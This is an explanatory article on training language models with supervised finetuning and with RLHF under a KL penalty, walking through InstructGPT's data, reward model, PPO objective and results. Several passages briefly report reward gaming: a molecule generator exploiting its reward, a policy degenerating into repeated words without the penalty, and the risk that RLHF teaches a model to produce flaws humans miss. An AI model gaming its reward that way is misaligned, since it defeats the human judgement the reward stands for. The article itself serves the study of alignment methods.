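# Reinforcement learning with KL penalties and supervised finetuning on human feedback for aligning language models

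## Background: pretrained language models, human feedback and KL divergence

A large language model acquires most of its abilities by learning to predict text. Developers then adjust its responses to suit users, mainly through supervised finetuning (SFT) and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In SFT, they train the model further on example responses, raising the probability of each one. In RLHF, the model produces its own responses, a second network scores them, and training adjusts the model to raise the scores. A penalty on KL divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another, keeps the model close to its starting point.

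Most developers now use both supervised finetuning (SFT) and reinforcement learning. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes modern post-training, the training that follows large-scale pretraining, as a mixture of SFT, tuning on human preferences, and reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check. Researchers still disagree about what each method contributes and whether one could replace the other.

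### Language models and next-token prediction

A language model is a probability distribution over sequences of tokens, where a token is a word, a piece of a word or a single character. Given any opening stretch of text, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary as the possible next one. Multiplying these probabilities along a text gives the probability of the whole:

p(text) = p(token 1) × p(token 2 | token 1) × p(token 3 | tokens 1 and 2) × …

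To generate text, a computer draws one token from the distribution, appends it, and repeats.

Pretraining sets the model's parameters, the billions of adjustable numbers inside it, using a very large collection of text, much of it from the web. The training procedure lowers a loss, which at each position is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Suppose a text has three tokens and the model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9. The whole text then has probability 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.36, and the total loss is −ln 0.36, or about 1.02. If the model had given all three tokens a probability of 1, the loss would be zero. Researchers call the resulting model a base model.

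A model that predicts web text well can be an awkward assistant. Asked for the capital of France, a base model may well continue with "What is the capital of Germany?", because lists of questions are common on the web. Lambert prompted Meta's base model Llama 3.1 405B Base with "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It continued with George W. Bush, moved on to the governor of Florida and John McCain, and then drifted into fragments about gambling law and the calendar. Tülu 3 405B, a post-trained model from the Allen Institute for AI, completed the same words with two sentences on Bush and his terms of office. Web pages do ramble like the base model's output, so it had not malfunctioned. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) notes that predicting the next token on a webpage is a different objective from following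 a user's instructions helpfully and safely.

The training text causes problems through its content as well as its form. Korbak (2024), in *Aligning language models with human preferences*, lists what a model picks up by imitating internet text: insults and threats, false claims, private details that it may repeat word for word, and the views of whichever groups write most online. The pretraining loss rewards predicting a falsehood as much as predicting a fact. A larger model trained on the same loss imitates all of this content better, so scale alone does not solve the problem. A carefully written prompt helps somewhat by making good text the likely continuation, but Korbak notes that finding prompts that reliably enforce a safety constraint is a hard search problem with no clear shortcuts.

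### Forms of human feedback

The pretraining loss contains no information about which texts people want. Labelers, whom developers pay to write or judge responses, supply that information in several forms.

A demonstration is a response that a labeler writes from scratch. It shows one acceptable answer but not how much worse other answers would be. A rating is a number that a labeler gives to an existing response; Ouyang and colleagues had labelers score overall quality from 1 to 7. In a comparison, the labeler sees two or more responses to the same prompt and says which is better. *Peering Through Preferences* (2023) formally distinguishes rating, where the labeler scores each response independently, from comparison, where the labeler gives a verdict on a pair and can declare a tie.

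RLHF usually uses comparisons between responses for practical reasons. According to the survey *Bridging the Gap* (2023), scoring a long answer with a single number is an ill-defined task, and the scores vary from person to person and often fail to separate responses of similar quality. People find ranking easier, and a labeler who ranks nine responses produces 36 pairwise comparisons at once. However, a comparison doesn't measure quality on an absolute scale. Lambert points out that the chosen response need not be correct, since the labeler may have picked the less bad of two wrong answers.

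Written critiques are the most detailed form of feedback. *Bridging the Gap* gives the example of a passage saying that artificial intelligence could transform industries but raises ethical concerns. A model summarises it as "AI can change industries." A labeler could score the summary 0.7 for relevance, but a written comment that it misses the ethical concerns identifies the fault and implies how to fix it. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) reports that such comments take about three times as long to collect as preferences.

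Each form fits the two training methods differently:

| Feedback | Use in supervised finetuning | Use in RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | Serves directly as a text to imitate | Provides no score to maximise, but trains the SFT model from which reinforcement learning starts |
| Rating | Selects or weights the responses to imitate | Serves as the target for a network that predicts scores |
| Comparison | Marks the preferred response as a text to imitate | Trains a reward model on the difference between two responses |
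| Written critique | Guides a rewrite of the response, which then serves as a text to imitate | Needs conversion into a score first |

SFT on feedback is SFT on examples that human judgements, or a model of those judgements, have selected, weighted, labelled or rewritten. In a simple case, OpenAI's FeedME procedure finetuned a model on human demonstrations and on model outputs that had received the highest possible rating. *Bridging the Gap* points out that this kind of filtering discards responses without positive feedback, along with whatever a model could have learned from them. Supervised training can avoid this loss if a developer keeps every response, attaches its feedback to the input, and trains the model to predict the response given the feedback. The model then also learns what poor responses look like, and a user can ask it for good ones.

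### The two losses

The SFT loss for a prompt and a response is

loss = − Σ log p(response token | prompt, earlier response tokens)

where the sum runs over the tokens of the response. This is the pretraining loss again, with one change: the sum skips the tokens of the prompt, so that the model learns to answer questions and not to write them. If the three probabilities in the earlier example belonged to a three-token response, the SFT loss would again be 1.02, and training would raise those three probabilities. Nothing in the formula refers to a worse response. Other responses become less likely only because probabilities must add up to one.

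RLHF needs a number to maximise, and it gets one from a reward model, a network that takes a prompt x and a response and returns a single score r. Developers usually build it from a language model by replacing the final layer, which would otherwise produce token probabilities, with a layer that produces one number. They then train it on comparisons with the loss

loss = − log σ(r(x, preferred) − r(x, rejected))

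Here σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The formula comes from the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that a judge prefers one item to another depends only on the difference between the two items' scores.

If the reward model gives the preferred response a score of 2 and the rejected one a score of 1, the difference is 1, σ(1) is about 0.73, and the loss is −ln 0.73, or about 0.31. The 0.73 is the probability the reward model assigns to the labeler's choice. If the scores were reversed, that probability would fall to about 0.27 and the loss would rise to about 1.31. Equal scores give a loss of about 0.69. The loss depends only on the difference between the scores, so 102 and 101 would give the same loss as 2 and 1, and a reward of 2 has no meaning by itself.

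Disagreement among the people who supply the comparisons limits how accurate a reward model can be. The labelers employed by Ouyang and colleagues agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. Reward models predicted the choices of labelers in their training data with 72.4% accuracy, and those of other labelers with 69.6% accuracy. This small drop suggests that the scores carry over fairly well to new labelers. But such a reward model still mispredicts a given labeler's choice on more than a quarter of pairs, and reinforcement learning trains the language model to maximise the reward model's output.

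This is why the KL penalty is there. During reinforcement learning, researchers call the language model in training the policy, and they keep a frozen copy of the starting point, usually the SFT model, as the reference model. Training then maximises

average reward − β × KL(policy, reference)

where the coefficient β sets how much reward the policy must gain to justify a given amount of drift.

### KL divergence and its two directions

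For two distributions P and Q over the same set of options, the KL divergence is

KL(P, Q) = Σ P(option) × log( P(option) / Q(option) )

The KL divergence between two distributions is zero when they are identical and positive otherwise. It is measured in nats when computed with natural logarithms. KL(P, Q) and KL(Q, P) are generally different, so KL divergence is not a true distance, though people often call it one.

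A case with two options shows the difference. Suppose that for some prompt only two responses are possible. The reference model gives each a probability of 0.5, and the policy, after training, gives them 0.9 and 0.1. Then

KL(policy, reference) = 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5) = 0.53 − 0.16 ≈ 0.37 nats

KL(reference, policy) = 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.1) = −0.29 + 0.80 ≈ 0.51 nats

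The logarithms are the same apart from their sign. What changes is the weighting: KL(policy, reference) averages over what the policy produces, and KL(reference, policy) averages over what the reference produces. The gap widens as the policy moves further towards one response:

| Policy | KL(policy, reference) | KL(reference, policy) |
|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0 | 0 |
| (0.9, 0.1) | 0.37 | 0.51 |
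| (0.99, 0.01) | 0.64 | 1.61 |
| (1, 0) | 0.69 | infinite |

KL(reference, policy) penalizes a policy for dropping responses that the reference model would give, and the penalty grows without limit as the policy's probability of giving such a response approaches zero. KL(policy, reference) penalizes a policy for producing text that the reference model would hardly ever produce. It penalizes omissions less, because a response that the policy never gives has zero weight in the average, as *TMPO* (2026), a paper on finetuning diffusion models, explains. For example, if the reference model gives some unusual style of answer 1% of the time and the policy drops that style entirely, keeping everything else in proportion, KL(policy, reference) is only 0.01 nats.

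Because of these tendencies, researchers call KL(policy, reference) mode-seeking and KL(reference, policy) mode-covering, where a mode is a cluster of likely responses. They also call them reverse KL and forward KL, names that are easy to mix up because they depend on which distribution stays fixed during training. *On numerical issues of divergences between nearly equal distributions* (2026) notes that the tendencies matter only when the trained model cannot match the fixed distribution exactly. If it could, the same model would bring both divergences to zero.

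RLHF normally uses KL(policy, reference), partly because it is easy to estimate. The policy already generates responses for the reward model to score, so we can estimate the KL by averaging, over those responses, the log probability under the policy minus the log probability under the reference. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) compared this with KL(reference, policy) while training a small model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, on mathematical reasoning. KL(policy, reference) worked better. The paper suggests this was probably because the other direction kept the model's output more varied than mathematics requires. The result is weak evidence that KL(policy, reference) is also better for tasks such as fiction or brainstorming, where variety is part of what people want.

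Supervised training already uses the opposite direction, KL(data, model), where "data" is the distribution the training texts come from. This divergence is the average of log data(text) − log model(text) over those texts. Training cannot change the first term, and the second is the ordinary next-token loss, so lowering the SFT loss is the same as lowering KL(data, model), as Lambert shows. The argument also holds for pretraining and helps explain how base models behave. A model that assigned zero probability to a kind of text found in its training data would have infinite loss, however much people disliked that kind of text.

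### Imitation or a score

Developers can use the same human judgements to train a model either to imitate the good responses or to maximise a score while staying close to the initial model. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022) describes imitation as an incentive to do the task as a human does it, and RLHF as an incentive to produce outputs in which humans find no flaws. A model trained with RLHF could surpass the people who wrote its examples, but it could also learn to produce flaws that they overlook.

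Defenders of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty hold that a model improves most by training on its own responses, including bad ones, and that the penalty keeps flaws in the reward model from misdirecting that training. Defenders of supervised finetuning on feedback reply that imitating well-chosen responses gives most of the benefit and is simpler and more stable. Korbak argues that reinforcement learning with a KL penalty approximates a particular target distribution, the reference model reweighted by reward. On this view, the two methods can share a goal and differ in how they approach it. More radically, his thesis also argues for bringing human preferences into pretraining itself, so that a model does not spend most of its training learning to imitate text that people will later want it to avoid.

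## How InstructGPT combined supervised finetuning and reinforcement learning

To make the InstructGPT models, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI finetuned GPT-3, the company's base model from 2020, on demonstrations, and then trained the result with reinforcement learning against a reward model. They started from GPT-3 models with 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters (1.3B, 6B and 175B). Researchers had already used this method to teach models to summarise text, and the InstructGPT team applied it to the much wider range of requests that OpenAI's customers sent.

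### Labelers and prompts

About 40 contractors from Upwork and Scale AI wrote the demonstrations, ranked the responses and judged the finished models. OpenAI screened candidates by having them flag sensitive text, rank model responses and write answers to delicate prompts. The researchers looked for roughly 75% agreement with their own flags and rankings, and an average score of 6 out of 7 on the written answers.

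The researchers instructed labelers to prioritize helpfulness to the user when producing training data, but to prioritize truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluations. The models' behavior reflects the training priority. For example, when the researchers asked how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught, the 175B InstructGPT model replied with a paragraph of tips.

The project also needed prompts that read like instructions, but GPT-3's customers didn't send many, so labelers wrote the first ones. OpenAI trained an early model on demonstrations for those prompts and released it in January 2021. Customers then typed instructions into that model through the Playground, a web page for trying out OpenAI's models, and these instructions became the main source of new prompts. The researchers removed near-duplicates, kept at most 200 prompts per user, and made sure no user's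 prompts appeared in both the training and the test data.

Ouyang and colleagues divided the training prompts into three datasets, with very different proportions of labeler and customer prompts:

| Dataset | Prompts from labelers | Prompts from customers | Total | What labelers added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 11,295 | 1,430 | 12,725 | A demonstration |
| Reward model | 6,623 | 26,584 | 33,207 | A ranking of 4 to 9 responses |
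| PPO | 0 | 31,144 | 31,144 | Nothing |

Labelers wrote almost 90% of the SFT prompts. These prompts were also less varied than their total suggests, because the researchers made several training examples from some instructions by rearranging the worked examples that came with them. Customers mostly wanted open-ended writing. Generation and brainstorming made up about 57% of the prompts in the reward model dataset, including requests such as a short story about a bear who befriends a seal at the beach.

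### Supervised finetuning on demonstrations

The demonstrations were short, averaging 38 tokens for labelers' own prompts and 88 for customers' prompts. The researchers trained GPT-3 on them for 16 epochs, or passes through the data.

InstructGPT's supervised finetuning (SFT) continued far longer than usual. The validation loss on held-out demonstrations began to worsen after the first epoch, which normally means that a model is memorising its training examples and that training should stop. The researchers continued because further epochs raised both the reward model's scores and the labelers' ratings. They chose the final SFT model by its reward model score, which had predicted human preferences better than the validation loss had.

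A likely explanation is that validation loss depends on the probability the model gives to the exact words a labeler wrote, while labelers rating the model see only its response. A model that has become overconfident in its own phrasing has a high loss whenever the labeler chose different words, even if its own response is just as good.

### The reward model

Labelers rated each response to a prompt, noted faults such as invented facts, and then ranked all the responses. Each ranking gave 6 to 36 pairwise comparisons.

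These pairs overlap heavily, since each of nine responses appears in eight of them. When the researchers shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted within a single pass. They fixed this by keeping all the pairs from a prompt in the same training step and averaging their losses. This version predicted held-out comparisons much better. It also needed less computation, because the reward model scored each response once instead of once for every pair it appeared in. The model still overfitted if training went beyond one epoch.

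The researchers used a single 6B reward model to train policies of all three sizes. A 175B version could reach a lower validation loss, but its training was less stable and it would have made reinforcement learning require much more compute. The researchers then shifted all the scores by a constant so that the labelers' demonstrations averaged zero. This shift doesn't change the loss, but it means that a response with a positive score scored higher than the average demonstration.

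Most of the ranked responses came from SFT models, and some came from models already trained with reinforcement learning. The last two stages can be repeated, with labelers ranking the newest policy's responses and the researchers training a new reward model and then a new policy.

### The PPO-ptx objective

For the reinforcement learning stage, Ouyang and colleagues used proximal policy optimization (PPO), an algorithm that John Schulman and colleagues published in 2017. They first finetuned GPT-3 again, for two epochs on the demonstrations with 10% pretraining text mixed in. They used this second SFT model, rather than the 16-epoch one, as the initial policy and kept a frozen copy of it as the reference model.

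Training then maximised

objective = average over prompts x and responses y of [ r(x, y) − β × log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) ] + γ × average over pretraining texts z of [ log π(z) ]

Here π is the policy and π_ref is the reference model. The prompts come from customers and the responses come from the policy, so the first average changes as the policy changes.

The reward model computes r(x, y). The average of the logarithm after β over the policy's responses is KL(policy, reference). For a single response, the logarithm can be negative, which adds a small bonus to the reward.

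The researchers set β to 0.02, close to the value that did best in labelers' ratings. At this setting, the penalty for a drift of 50 nats is one point of reward, equal to the gap between the two responses in the earlier 73% example. A one-point gain in reward would therefore offset a drift of up to 50 nats, or a quarter of a nat per token in a 200-token response, which leaves the policy a good deal of room to change.

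The last term is the pretraining objective again, which raises the probability of text from GPT-3's original training data. Its coefficient γ was 27.8. The researchers added this term because their first reinforcement learning runs had lowered performance on academic benchmarks. They called models trained with it PPO-ptx and models trained without it (γ = 0) PPO. Unless they specify otherwise, they use "InstructGPT" to mean the PPO-ptx models.

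### One response through a PPO step

Suppose the policy is partway through training and receives the prompt "Name some rare gems". It samples one token at a time from its own probabilities and produces "Try black opal", which we treat as three tokens for simplicity. The reward model scores the finished response 1.2. In the table below, the probabilities, the score and the value estimates are hypothetical, but β is 0.02, the value InstructGPT used.

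| | Try | black | opal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability under the policy | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.90 |
| Probability under the reference model | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Log of the ratio | 0.69 | 0 | 0.41 |
| KL penalty | 0.014 | 0 | 0.008 |
| Reward model score | – | – | 1.2 |
| Reward at this token | −0.014 | 0 | 1.192 |
| Reward from here to the end | 1.178 | 1.192 | 1.192 |
| Value estimate | 0.70 | 0.90 | 1.10 |
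| Advantage | 0.48 | 0.29 | 0.09 |

The reward model scores complete responses, so its score is added only at the last token, while the KL penalty applies at every token. "Try" gets the largest penalty because the policy is now twice as likely as the reference model to produce it, and "black" gets none because both models give it the same probability.

A response is worth reinforcing only if it earns more reward than the policy usually gets on that prompt. If the policy usually earned 1.5 on this prompt, a reward of 1.2 would be worse than usual. PPO therefore uses a second network, the value function, to estimate before each token how much reward is still to come. A token's advantage is the reward that actually followed minus this estimate. All three tokens here had positive advantages, and "Try" had the largest. Ouyang and colleagues used a 6B value function initialised from the reward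 model.

The table uses the simplest way to calculate an advantage. The InstructGPT team used generalized advantage estimation, which blends this calculation with others that use rewards from fewer future tokens. The shortest of these, for "Try", adds the reward at that token (−0.014) to the value estimate at the next token (0.90) and subtracts the current value estimate (0.70), giving about 0.19. These shorter estimates vary less between sampled responses, but their accuracy depends on how accurate the value function is.

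PPO then updates the policy to increase the following quantity for each token:

min( ratio × advantage, clip(ratio, 0.8, 1.2) × advantage )

The ratio is the token's current probability under the policy divided by its probability when the policy sampled it. The clip function replaces any ratio below 0.8 with 0.8 and any ratio above 1.2 with 1.2. "Try" had a probability of 0.50 and a positive advantage, so raising its probability increases the objective only up to 0.60. If the advantage had been negative, lowering the probability would have increased the objective only down to 0.40. The probability can still move outside this range, because updates for other tokens also affect it.

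The InstructGPT policy generated responses in batches of 512. The researchers split each batch at random into eight groups of 64 and made one update per group, adding the gradient from the pretraining text to the gradient from PPO. Clipping had no effect on the first update, because the policy had not yet changed and every probability ratio was 1, but it began to matter on later updates. After the eighth update, the policy generated a new batch. A full run used 256,000 responses to about 31,000 prompts, or roughly eight responses per prompt.

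Clipping discourages large moves away from the policy that generated the current batch, while the KL penalty discourages moving far from the SFT model. With clipping alone, hundreds of small moves in the same direction could still take the policy a long way from the SFT model.

A PPO update is similar to a supervised finetuning (SFT) update. When PPO's probability ratio is 1, the gradient for a token is the SFT gradient for that token multiplied by its advantage. If every advantage were 1, the update would train the policy to imitate its own response. Because advantages can be negative, the policy also learns to make some of its own responses less likely.

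### Preference results

Labelers compared the models on prompts from customers whose data was not used in training. They preferred the 175B InstructGPT model to the 175B GPT-3 model 85 ± 3% of the time, and also preferred the 1.3B InstructGPT model to the 175B GPT-3 model, which is more than 100 times larger. Labelers who had supplied no training data preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate, so the models had not merely learned the preferences of the labelers who supplied their training data.

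GPT-3 was at a disadvantage partly because it had not been prompted to act as an assistant. The researchers therefore also tested it with a prefix of worked examples that put it into an instruction-following mode. Two of them competed to find the best prefix, spending an hour each, and the prefix with the highest reward model score won. GPT-3 did better with this prefix, but labelers still preferred InstructGPT 71 ± 4% of the time.

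Ouyang and colleagues report in the introduction to their preprint that InstructGPT had a win rate of 73.4 ± 2% against the 175B SFT baseline. They left this number out of the main text of the NeurIPS version, but both versions report the same ranking, from worst to best: plain GPT-3, GPT-3 with the prefix, the SFT models and the PPO models. Adding pretraining text made little difference to labelers' preferences.

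InstructGPT also invented facts less often. On tasks where a response should use only information in the prompt, such as summarisation, it made something up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. It still made some odd mistakes. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it accepted the premise and listed several theories. When asked what happens when someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin, it wrote that there was no way to predict the outcome. The researchers suspect that this hedging came partly from the feedback, because they had told labelers to reward humility about uncertain claims. If labelers tended to prefer answers that hedge, the reward model would have learned to score those answers higher, and PPO would have trained the policy to hedge more.

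### The toxicity evaluation

The SFT model looked better on toxicity. Ouyang and colleagues used RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of sentence openings that a model has to continue. They scored the continuations with the Perspective API, an automatic toxicity classifier. The average scores for the 175B models, where higher means more toxic, were:

| Instruction before the sentence | GPT-3 | SFT | InstructGPT |
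|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.231 | 0.211 | 0.234 |
| Be polite, respectful and unbiased | 0.233 | 0.199 | 0.196 |
| Be as biased and offensive as possible | 0.285 | 0.256 | 0.400 |

InstructGPT was less toxic than GPT-3 only when prompted to be respectful, and it was much more toxic than both GPT-3 and the SFT model when prompted to be offensive. One would expect both results from a model that follows instructions more closely. The SFT model's toxicity changed less in either direction.

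Labelers also rated continuations of 1,729 of these openings. They scored the SFT model's continuations least toxic but also lowest for continuity, meaning how plausibly the text carried on from the opening, and ranked them last overall. The researchers suggest that the model may have produced very short or degenerate text. This is plausible because the demonstrations were short, and a model that has learned to write only a few words is less likely to produce something toxic. The low toxicity is therefore weak evidence that imitation produced a safer model, and the low ranking may be due as much to the demonstrations as to the training method.

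### Why the win rate does not isolate reinforcement learning

The two models differed in much more than the training algorithm, so the 73.4% win rate does not measure how much better reinforcement learning is than supervised finetuning.

The most important difference between the two models is the feedback they learned from. The SFT baseline learned from about 13,000 demonstrations, while the PPO model also learned, through the reward model, from rankings of responses to 33,000 prompts. The baseline never trained on those rankings, which influenced it only through the choice of the final SFT model. The additional human judgements could have improved the PPO model regardless of the algorithm used.

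The prompts also differed. Only 11% of the SFT prompts came from customers, while all the prompts used for PPO and the main evaluation did. The PPO model was therefore trained on the kind of request that labelers later used to compare the two models. Some of this advantage should be credited to the reward model, which, once trained, can score responses to any number of new prompts. Supervised finetuning on 31,000 more prompts would have required people to write the demonstrations. However, a developer could also use the reward model's scores to select responses for supervised finetuning, without PPO.

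Ouyang and colleagues also trained and selected the models differently. They trained the baseline with SFT for 16 epochs, but started the PPO model from a version trained for two epochs with some pretraining text mixed in. The PPO-ptx models received more pretraining text throughout reinforcement learning. The researchers selected the baseline by its reward model score and the final PPO models by labelers' ratings. This last difference probably had a small effect, because they tried only two learning rates for PPO at 175B.

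The 85% and 73.4% figures are good evidence that the whole pipeline worked, but they don't show how much of the gain over SFT came from PPO and how much from the extra feedback and better-matched prompts. Separating these effects would require giving both methods the same initial model, prompts and human judgements.

The InstructGPT team suggests other ways to use the comparisons in its section on open questions. These include expert iteration, in which a model repeatedly searches for better responses and then imitates them, and "simpler behavior cloning methods that use a subset of the comparison data". Behavior cloning is another name for supervised imitation. The simplest version would finetune only on the responses that labelers liked best. OpenAI was already offering its customers models trained in much this way.

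### The models OpenAI released as InstructGPT

On 27 January 2022, OpenAI announced that InstructGPT models had become the default on its API, through which customers use its models. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) names RLHF as the core technique and describes the demonstrations, the reward model and PPO. Only a footnote mentions that the API models were updated versions, trained on the same human feedback data with a "similar but slightly different training method" that OpenAI planned to describe in a later publication.

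The description eventually appeared in OpenAI's "Model index for researchers", a page that has since gone offline. *Benchmarking Generation and Evaluation Capabilities of Large Language Models* (2023) reproduces two of its entries. OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 with FeedME, the supervised procedure mentioned earlier, using model samples that labelers rated 7 out of 7 for overall quality alongside the demonstrations. It trained text-davinci-003 with PPO against reward models. *A Comprehensive Capability Analysis of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 Series Models* (2023) expands FeedME as "Feedback Made Easy" and adds text-davinci-001, another FeedME model. The family therefore looks like this:

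| Model | Built on | Training on human feedback |
|---|---|---|
| First InstructGPT release, January 2021 | GPT-3 | SFT on demonstrations |
| InstructGPT in the 2022 paper | GPT-3 | SFT on demonstrations, then PPO-ptx |
| text-davinci-001 | davinci, the largest GPT-3 model | FeedME |
| text-davinci-002 | code-davinci-002, a successor to GPT-3 trained on text and source code | FeedME |
| text-davinci-003 | Described as an improved text-davinci-002 | PPO |

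The name "InstructGPT" is older than the reinforcement learning version. Ouyang and colleagues use it in a footnote for earlier models trained only on demonstrations, and in an appendix they describe the first InstructGPT model as a product of supervised learning. In their introduction, however, they describe the full pipeline and give the name to "the resulting models", meaning those trained with PPO. OpenAI's customers knew InstructGPT as a product line that followed instructions, while readers of the paper knew it as a training method that ended in reinforcement learning.

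Many people assumed that text-davinci-002 was an RLHF model. Some researchers spent months attributing its peculiarities to RLHF, especially its tendency to give nearly the same answer each time it received the same prompt, before they learned that OpenAI had trained it with supervised finetuning. Their observations remained valid, but RLHF either was not necessary to produce this narrow range of answers or had contributed indirectly.

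Reinforcement learning could have influenced text-davinci-002 indirectly, because FeedME trains a model to imitate other models' responses as well as people's. Jan Leike, one of the leaders of the InstructGPT project, later said that the samples came from a mix of previously trained models, with very few from base models, if any. He did not specify how OpenAI had trained those models, but some of the responses that labelers ranked for the 2022 paper came from PPO policies. If FeedME's top-rated samples included responses like these, text-davinci-002 could have learned behaviors that reinforcement learning had produced in other models.

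FeedME, the method used to train text-davinci-002, was close to the behaviour cloning that the paper left for future work. Comparing that model with text-davinci-003, which was trained with PPO, gives a better-matched comparison than the one in the paper, because both models learned from judgements of model responses. But the public descriptions don't establish that OpenAI used the same prompts, feedback and initial model for both. The methods would also have used the same ratings differently, since FeedME ignores a response rated 5, while a reward model can still learn that it was better than one rated 3. Comparing text-davinci-001 with text-davinci-002 is no more helpful for judging PPO, because they share a training method and differ in their base models.

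## The case for reinforcement learning with a KL penalty

The InstructGPT comparisons do not establish how much reinforcement learning adds to supervised finetuning, but its supporters argue that a score can teach a model things that examples cannot. They also cite earlier experiments in which people preferred summaries by models trained with reinforcement learning to the human-written originals. Their case has included a KL penalty from the start, because the researchers who introduced it did not trust any reward enough to maximise it alone.

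### What a score can teach

People can often recognise a good answer that they could not have written. For example, most listeners can say which of two melodies they prefer, but few could compose either. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, expect reward models to scale better than demonstrations to tasks that take great skill or a lot of time to demonstrate well. They also acknowledge that on some harder tasks, people cannot easily evaluate the model's output either.

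Another argument for reinforcement learning is that it trains the model on responses the model wrote itself. During supervised finetuning, the model predicts each token of a response from earlier tokens that a person wrote, but when it answers a user, the earlier tokens are its own. One odd choice puts it in a context unlike its training examples, which makes further odd choices more likely. Even small error rates add up over a long response. If a model had a 1% chance of making an error at each token, about 87% of its 200-token responses would contain at least one. In reinforcement learning, the model produces the whole response itself, and the score reflects any errors it made along the way. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) makes this point when it recommends reinforcement learning for correcting mistakes that supervised learning would not catch.

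A model can also learn from bad responses. Suppose it can give three responses to a prompt: a good answer, a fluent but false one, and a second good answer in different words. The table shows the effect of a single update that either imitates the first good answer or gives the false answer an advantage of −1.

| | Good answer | False answer | Second good answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
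| After imitating the good answer | 0.68 | 0.18 | 0.14 |
| After penalising the false answer | 0.68 | 0.12 | 0.20 |

The figures assume a gradient step of size 1 on the logits, the numbers that a model converts into probabilities. Imitation makes both of the other responses less likely, including the good one. Penalising the false answer lowers its probability further and leaves that of the second good answer unchanged. In a real language model, the responses share tokens and parameters, so the effects are less clear-cut.

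Finally, a model trained with reinforcement learning can outperform the people who wrote its demonstrations. The supervised loss is lowest when the model reproduces the demonstrations in proportion to how often they occur, including the weak ones. But if a policy produces a response better than any demonstration and the reward model scores it higher, reinforcement learning makes that response more likely. How well people can judge responses, and how well the reward model has learned their judgements, then limit the policy's performance.

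### KL control and the melody experiments

The KL penalty comes from KL control, a branch of control theory in which an agent maximises a reward while staying close to a given prior policy. In *Sequence Tutor*, Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016) applied KL control to networks that generate sequences. They first trained a small recurrent network to predict the next note in melodies from 30,000 songs. The network reached 92% accuracy on held-out melodies. Despite this accuracy, when it composed its own melodies, 63% of the notes belonged to stretches that repeated the same note too often.

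The researchers then froze one copy of the network and trained another with reinforcement learning. The reward came from rules based on a composition textbook, such as staying in key, starting on the tonic and repeating short motifs. Training maximised

average reward / c − KL(policy, frozen copy)

Multiplying by c gives average reward − c × KL(policy, frozen copy), which is the RLHF objective with c in place of β. The frozen copy serves the same purpose as the reference model in InstructGPT.

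Jaques and colleagues tried three algorithms for this kind of training. All three nearly eliminated the excessive repetition, and the two best raised the share of notes belonging to a motif from 6% to about 75%. In a study with 192 ratings, listeners found the melodies from all three significantly more pleasing than the original network's.

They also trained a network on the rules alone, without the frozen copy. The original network gave this version's notes an average log probability of −3.65, or a probability of about 0.026, which is about the same as choosing at random among the 38 possible actions (1/38). By this measure, training on the rules alone had erased what the network had learned from real songs.

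The researchers combined the two sources because neither was reliable enough alone. The rules covered only part of what makes a melody pleasant, and the network trained only on songs produced melodies that wandered and repeated themselves. Earlier work had mostly used supervised training as a starting point for reinforcement learning, then let the reward overwrite what the network had learned. That is reasonable if the reward captures the whole task, but a handwritten reward rarely does.

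Their second experiment, on generating drug-like molecules, shows how much the results still depend on the reward. A model could exploit an early version of the reward by repeatedly producing the one-letter molecule "N" or by producing long chains of carbon, so the researchers penalised both. The final model produced valid molecules 36% of the time, up from 30%, and the molecules were easier to synthesise. But a broader measure of drug-likeness fell from 0.68 to 0.42 because the molecules had become simpler. Simple molecules scored well on most of the reward and were also fairly likely under the original network, so the KL penalty did little to discourage them.

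### Ziegler's three reasons for the penalty

At OpenAI, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, replaced the handwritten rules with a reward model trained on human choices. They used a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2. Labelers picked the best of four continuations of each passage, which spread the effort of reading the passage over several responses. The researchers then trained the policy with PPO and, following Jaques and colleagues, subtracted a KL penalty from the reward, for which they gave three reasons.

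It acts as an entropy bonus, where entropy measures how widely a distribution spreads its probability. The KL divergence splits into two parts:

KL(policy, reference) = average log π(response) − average log π_ref(response)

The first part of the KL is the policy's negative entropy, so subtracting the KL from the reward rewards the policy for varied responses. Without this bonus, the best policy would always give the highest-scoring response to each prompt. The penalty discourages such a collapse. If the reference model gave that response a probability of one in a million, always giving it would mean a KL of 13.8 nats.

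The penalty also keeps the policy's outputs within the range where the reward model is valid. The reward model learned from continuations that the original model generated, so its scores for very different text are extrapolations. A year later, Stiennon and colleagues gave the same reason for keeping the penalty in their summarisation work.

The last reason for the KL penalty is that it covered qualities that labelers were not asked to judge. Ziegler and colleagues asked labelers to judge only how happy or how vividly descriptive a continuation was, and relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic. A policy they trained against an automatic sentiment classifier without the penalty produced strings of disconnected words, including "easily easily easily". This reason matters less when labelers judge the overall quality of responses, as they did for InstructGPT, because incoherent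 text should then get a low score.

### Adjusting β to reach a chosen KL

A fixed β does not fix how far the policy moves. Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended with quite different KL divergences, which made them hard to compare. For some experiments they therefore chose the KL they wanted and let a controller adjust β during training:

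error = clip( (current KL − target KL) / target KL, −0.2, 0.2 )

new β = β × (1 + 0.1 × error)

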